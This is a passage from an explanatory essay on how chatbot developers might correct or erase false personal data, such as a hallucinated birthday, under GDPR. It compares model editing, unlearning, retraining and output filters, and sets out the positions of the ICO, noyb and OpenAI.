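Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They traced the loss of general abilities to damage in the dominant patterns of the network's weights, and by protecting those patterns they kept models largely intact in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Making several corrections about one person is a separate difficulty. Holmen would need several, since the false story covered killings, a trial and a sentence. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method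 for edits that share a subject, which scored 67.3% overall on a Llama model after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40.

Most of this research used open models far smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots. Larger models might tolerate more edits, but outsiders cannot test this on a model whose developer keeps its parameters secret.

Unlearning tries to remove information from a model. Engineers specify what the model should forget and what it should keep, then adjust its parameters to make the unwanted information less probable without disturbing the rest. According to *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), an edit replaces an answer with a chosen one, while unlearning aims to leave the answer empty, though an edit can also install a refusal. Editing the model to give the correct date therefore resembles rectification, while unlearning resembles erasure.

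To unlearn a fact, engineers first have to know that the model has learned it. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposes checking this by comparing the probability that a model gives to a true statement about someone with the probabilities it gives to false alternatives, using many wordings. Tests on 200 people and 15 models showed that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more about people with a larger web presence. Staufer adds that most unlearning methods lack provable guarantees, and that people can often recover the supposedly forgotten information. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls for more safeguards before anyone uses model editing to unlearn information.

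Unlearning is poorly suited to correcting a hallucinated birthday, because no training document contains the false date. Suppose a model gives "3 September" a probability of 40%, the right date 1%, and all other wrong dates a combined 59%. If engineers make it forget "3 September" and the other dates keep their relative probabilities, the right date rises to only 1.7% and the other wrong dates to 98.3%, so the model will almost always give a different wrong birthday.

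Retraining a model from scratch is the most expensive option, but it is the only sure way to remove a particular document's influence, so it would help someone defamed by a mistaken article. OpenAI's promise to filter the Dutch complainant's details out of future training would affect only later models. noyb argues that Holmen cannot be certain the false story has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Retraining would not fix an invented birthday if the new training text still lacked the date, because the new model would also have to guess. Removing more text about Schrems could make its guesses worse. The model would need to be trained to decline to answer, which OpenAI can attempt without starting from scratch.

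### Which options would satisfy the law?

No regulator has ruled on these methods individually. The table gives the most likely result for Schrems's birthday, based on what a user who asks for the date would receive.

| Method | What the user receives | Rectified, erased or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking his name | Nothing about him at all | Erased from answers, with much true information |
| Filtering the claim | An answer without a birthday | Erased from answers |
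| Supplying a source or note | The right date, or a statement that it is not public | Rectified, whenever the model uses the source |
| Fine-tuning | The right date or a refusal, most of the time | Rectified or erased, if repeated tests confirm it |
| Editing parameters | The same | The same, if the model still works otherwise |
| Unlearning one wrong date | Probably another wrong date | Neither |
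| Retraining on the same kind of text | Probably another wrong date | Neither |

The two options that change the model most deeply do the least to correct this error. The options would rank differently if a false article had caused the error, because retraining without the article could remove the claim at its source, while a filter would leave the model able to repeat it wherever the filter did not apply.

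If a court held that the parameters contain personal data about Schrems, the first three methods might not be enough, because they do not change the model. noyb takes this view, saying that companies cannot simply "hide" false information while still processing it internally. This objection is serious when a model has memorised a false accusation, but weaker for a birthday that the model makes up anew each time, because there may be no stored date to hide.

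A sensible provider would combine methods. It could filter the wrong date on the day the complaint arrives, which would also meet a demand under Article 18. It could then add a note to the model's input and include the case when it trains the next version to decline to answer. The note and the filter would carry over to that version, but engineers would have to repeat any edit to the old model's parameters.

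### Is technical impossibility a defence?

noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that technology has to follow the law, "not the other way around". Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* similarly says that regulators cannot permit technologies that are unable to uphold people's rights just for the sake of innovation. The EDPB's taskforce also rejected technical difficulty as an excuse.

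OpenAI can answer that the accuracy principle requires only "every reasonable step", and that it cannot be required to take a step that does not exist. This is a good defence to the charge that ChatGPT should never have produced a wrong date. It is less convincing once Schrems has proved the error and asked for a correction, because Article 16 does not mention reasonable steps. Legislators included such limits in nearby provisions. Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients if doing so is impossible, and Article 17(2) lets a controller that has made data public consider available technology and cost when deciding how to inform other controllers. A court could conclude that legislators left the limit out of Article 16 on purpose.

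A court might also read proportionality into Article 16, since the Court of Justice stressed in *TU and RE* that data protection is not an absolute right. Making a company retrain a model used by millions of people over one wrong birthday would be disproportionate, particularly as retraining would not work. But the company might still have to act. Italy's 2023 order addressed the same problem by requiring OpenAI to erase data that it could not correct, and a company can prevent a chatbot from repeating a false birthday by having it decline to give one.

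noyb goes too far if it means that a company may not offer a system that sometimes makes mistakes about people. OpenAI's position has the opposite weakness, because it treats the difficulty of making a model always right as a reason not to fix an error that it knows about.

### What the ICO expects

The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) set out how these rights apply in the UK. They cover personal data in training text, fine-tuning examples, users' questions, outputs and the model itself. Developers must deal with a request for rectification within one month, or three with an extension, and in a way that others can verify. The ICO asked whether filters were enough.

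Developers replied that retraining a model to remove someone's data was impractical, and that companies should handle rectification and erasure in the application, mainly with output filters. Civil-society groups said that a company unable to uphold people's rights was acting unlawfully and should retrain its model on compliant data. The ICO's December 2024 response was closer to the civil-society groups' position on principle. It said that filters "may not be sufficient" because they do not remove data from the model, and that organisations need a way to fulfil requests for both the training data and any model that contains personal data. Organisations without an effective way to do this may be processing data unlawfully, depending on their legal ground.

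The ICO did not order anyone to retrain a model, and it said that unlearning does not yet scale to large models. It therefore expects companies to have a mechanism that it has not identified. A company may sometimes refuse to erase data because it has an overriding legitimate interest in using them, but the ICO said that a company cannot refuse rectification on that ground if the person has the required evidence that the data are wrong.

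### OpenAI's current procedure

People can now use an OpenAI form, without an account, to ask that ChatGPT stop giving certain information about them. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* tells them to submit that information, links to the chats where it appeared, precise reasons and proof of identity. They can use the form to request removal but not correction. OpenAI's European privacy policy, updated in August 2026, invites requests for correction, but the company promises only to consider them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

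OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence the person sends and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. The Court allowed Google to take a similar approach. OpenAI also treats accuracy as one of several factors, including the person's role in public life and the public interest, and says that clearly incorrect information "may weigh in favour of removal". Treating accuracy as only one factor is hard to reconcile with *TU and RE*, at least if the ruling applies to chatbots, because the Court refused to count freedom of information in favour of content when more than a minor part of it is inaccurate.

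OpenAI's published figures do not show how well the procedure works, because they do not separate changes to account details from corrections of ChatGPT's answers. *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, of which OpenAI denied 1,066, or 1.4%, and gives an average response time of less than 72 hours. Most of the requests probably concerned account details, since OpenAI was telling Schrems that year that it could not correct his birthday. If 2% concerned answers, that would be about 1,500 requests, more than the 1,000 edits that ruined three of the models in the 2026 test.

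The request for links to chats is also easier to meet for people who have seen the false answer themselves. Schrems could supply links, but if a neighbour tells Ms Gray that ChatGPT gave the wrong date for her birthday, she may have no link to send, and she may get a different date when she asks ChatGPT herself.
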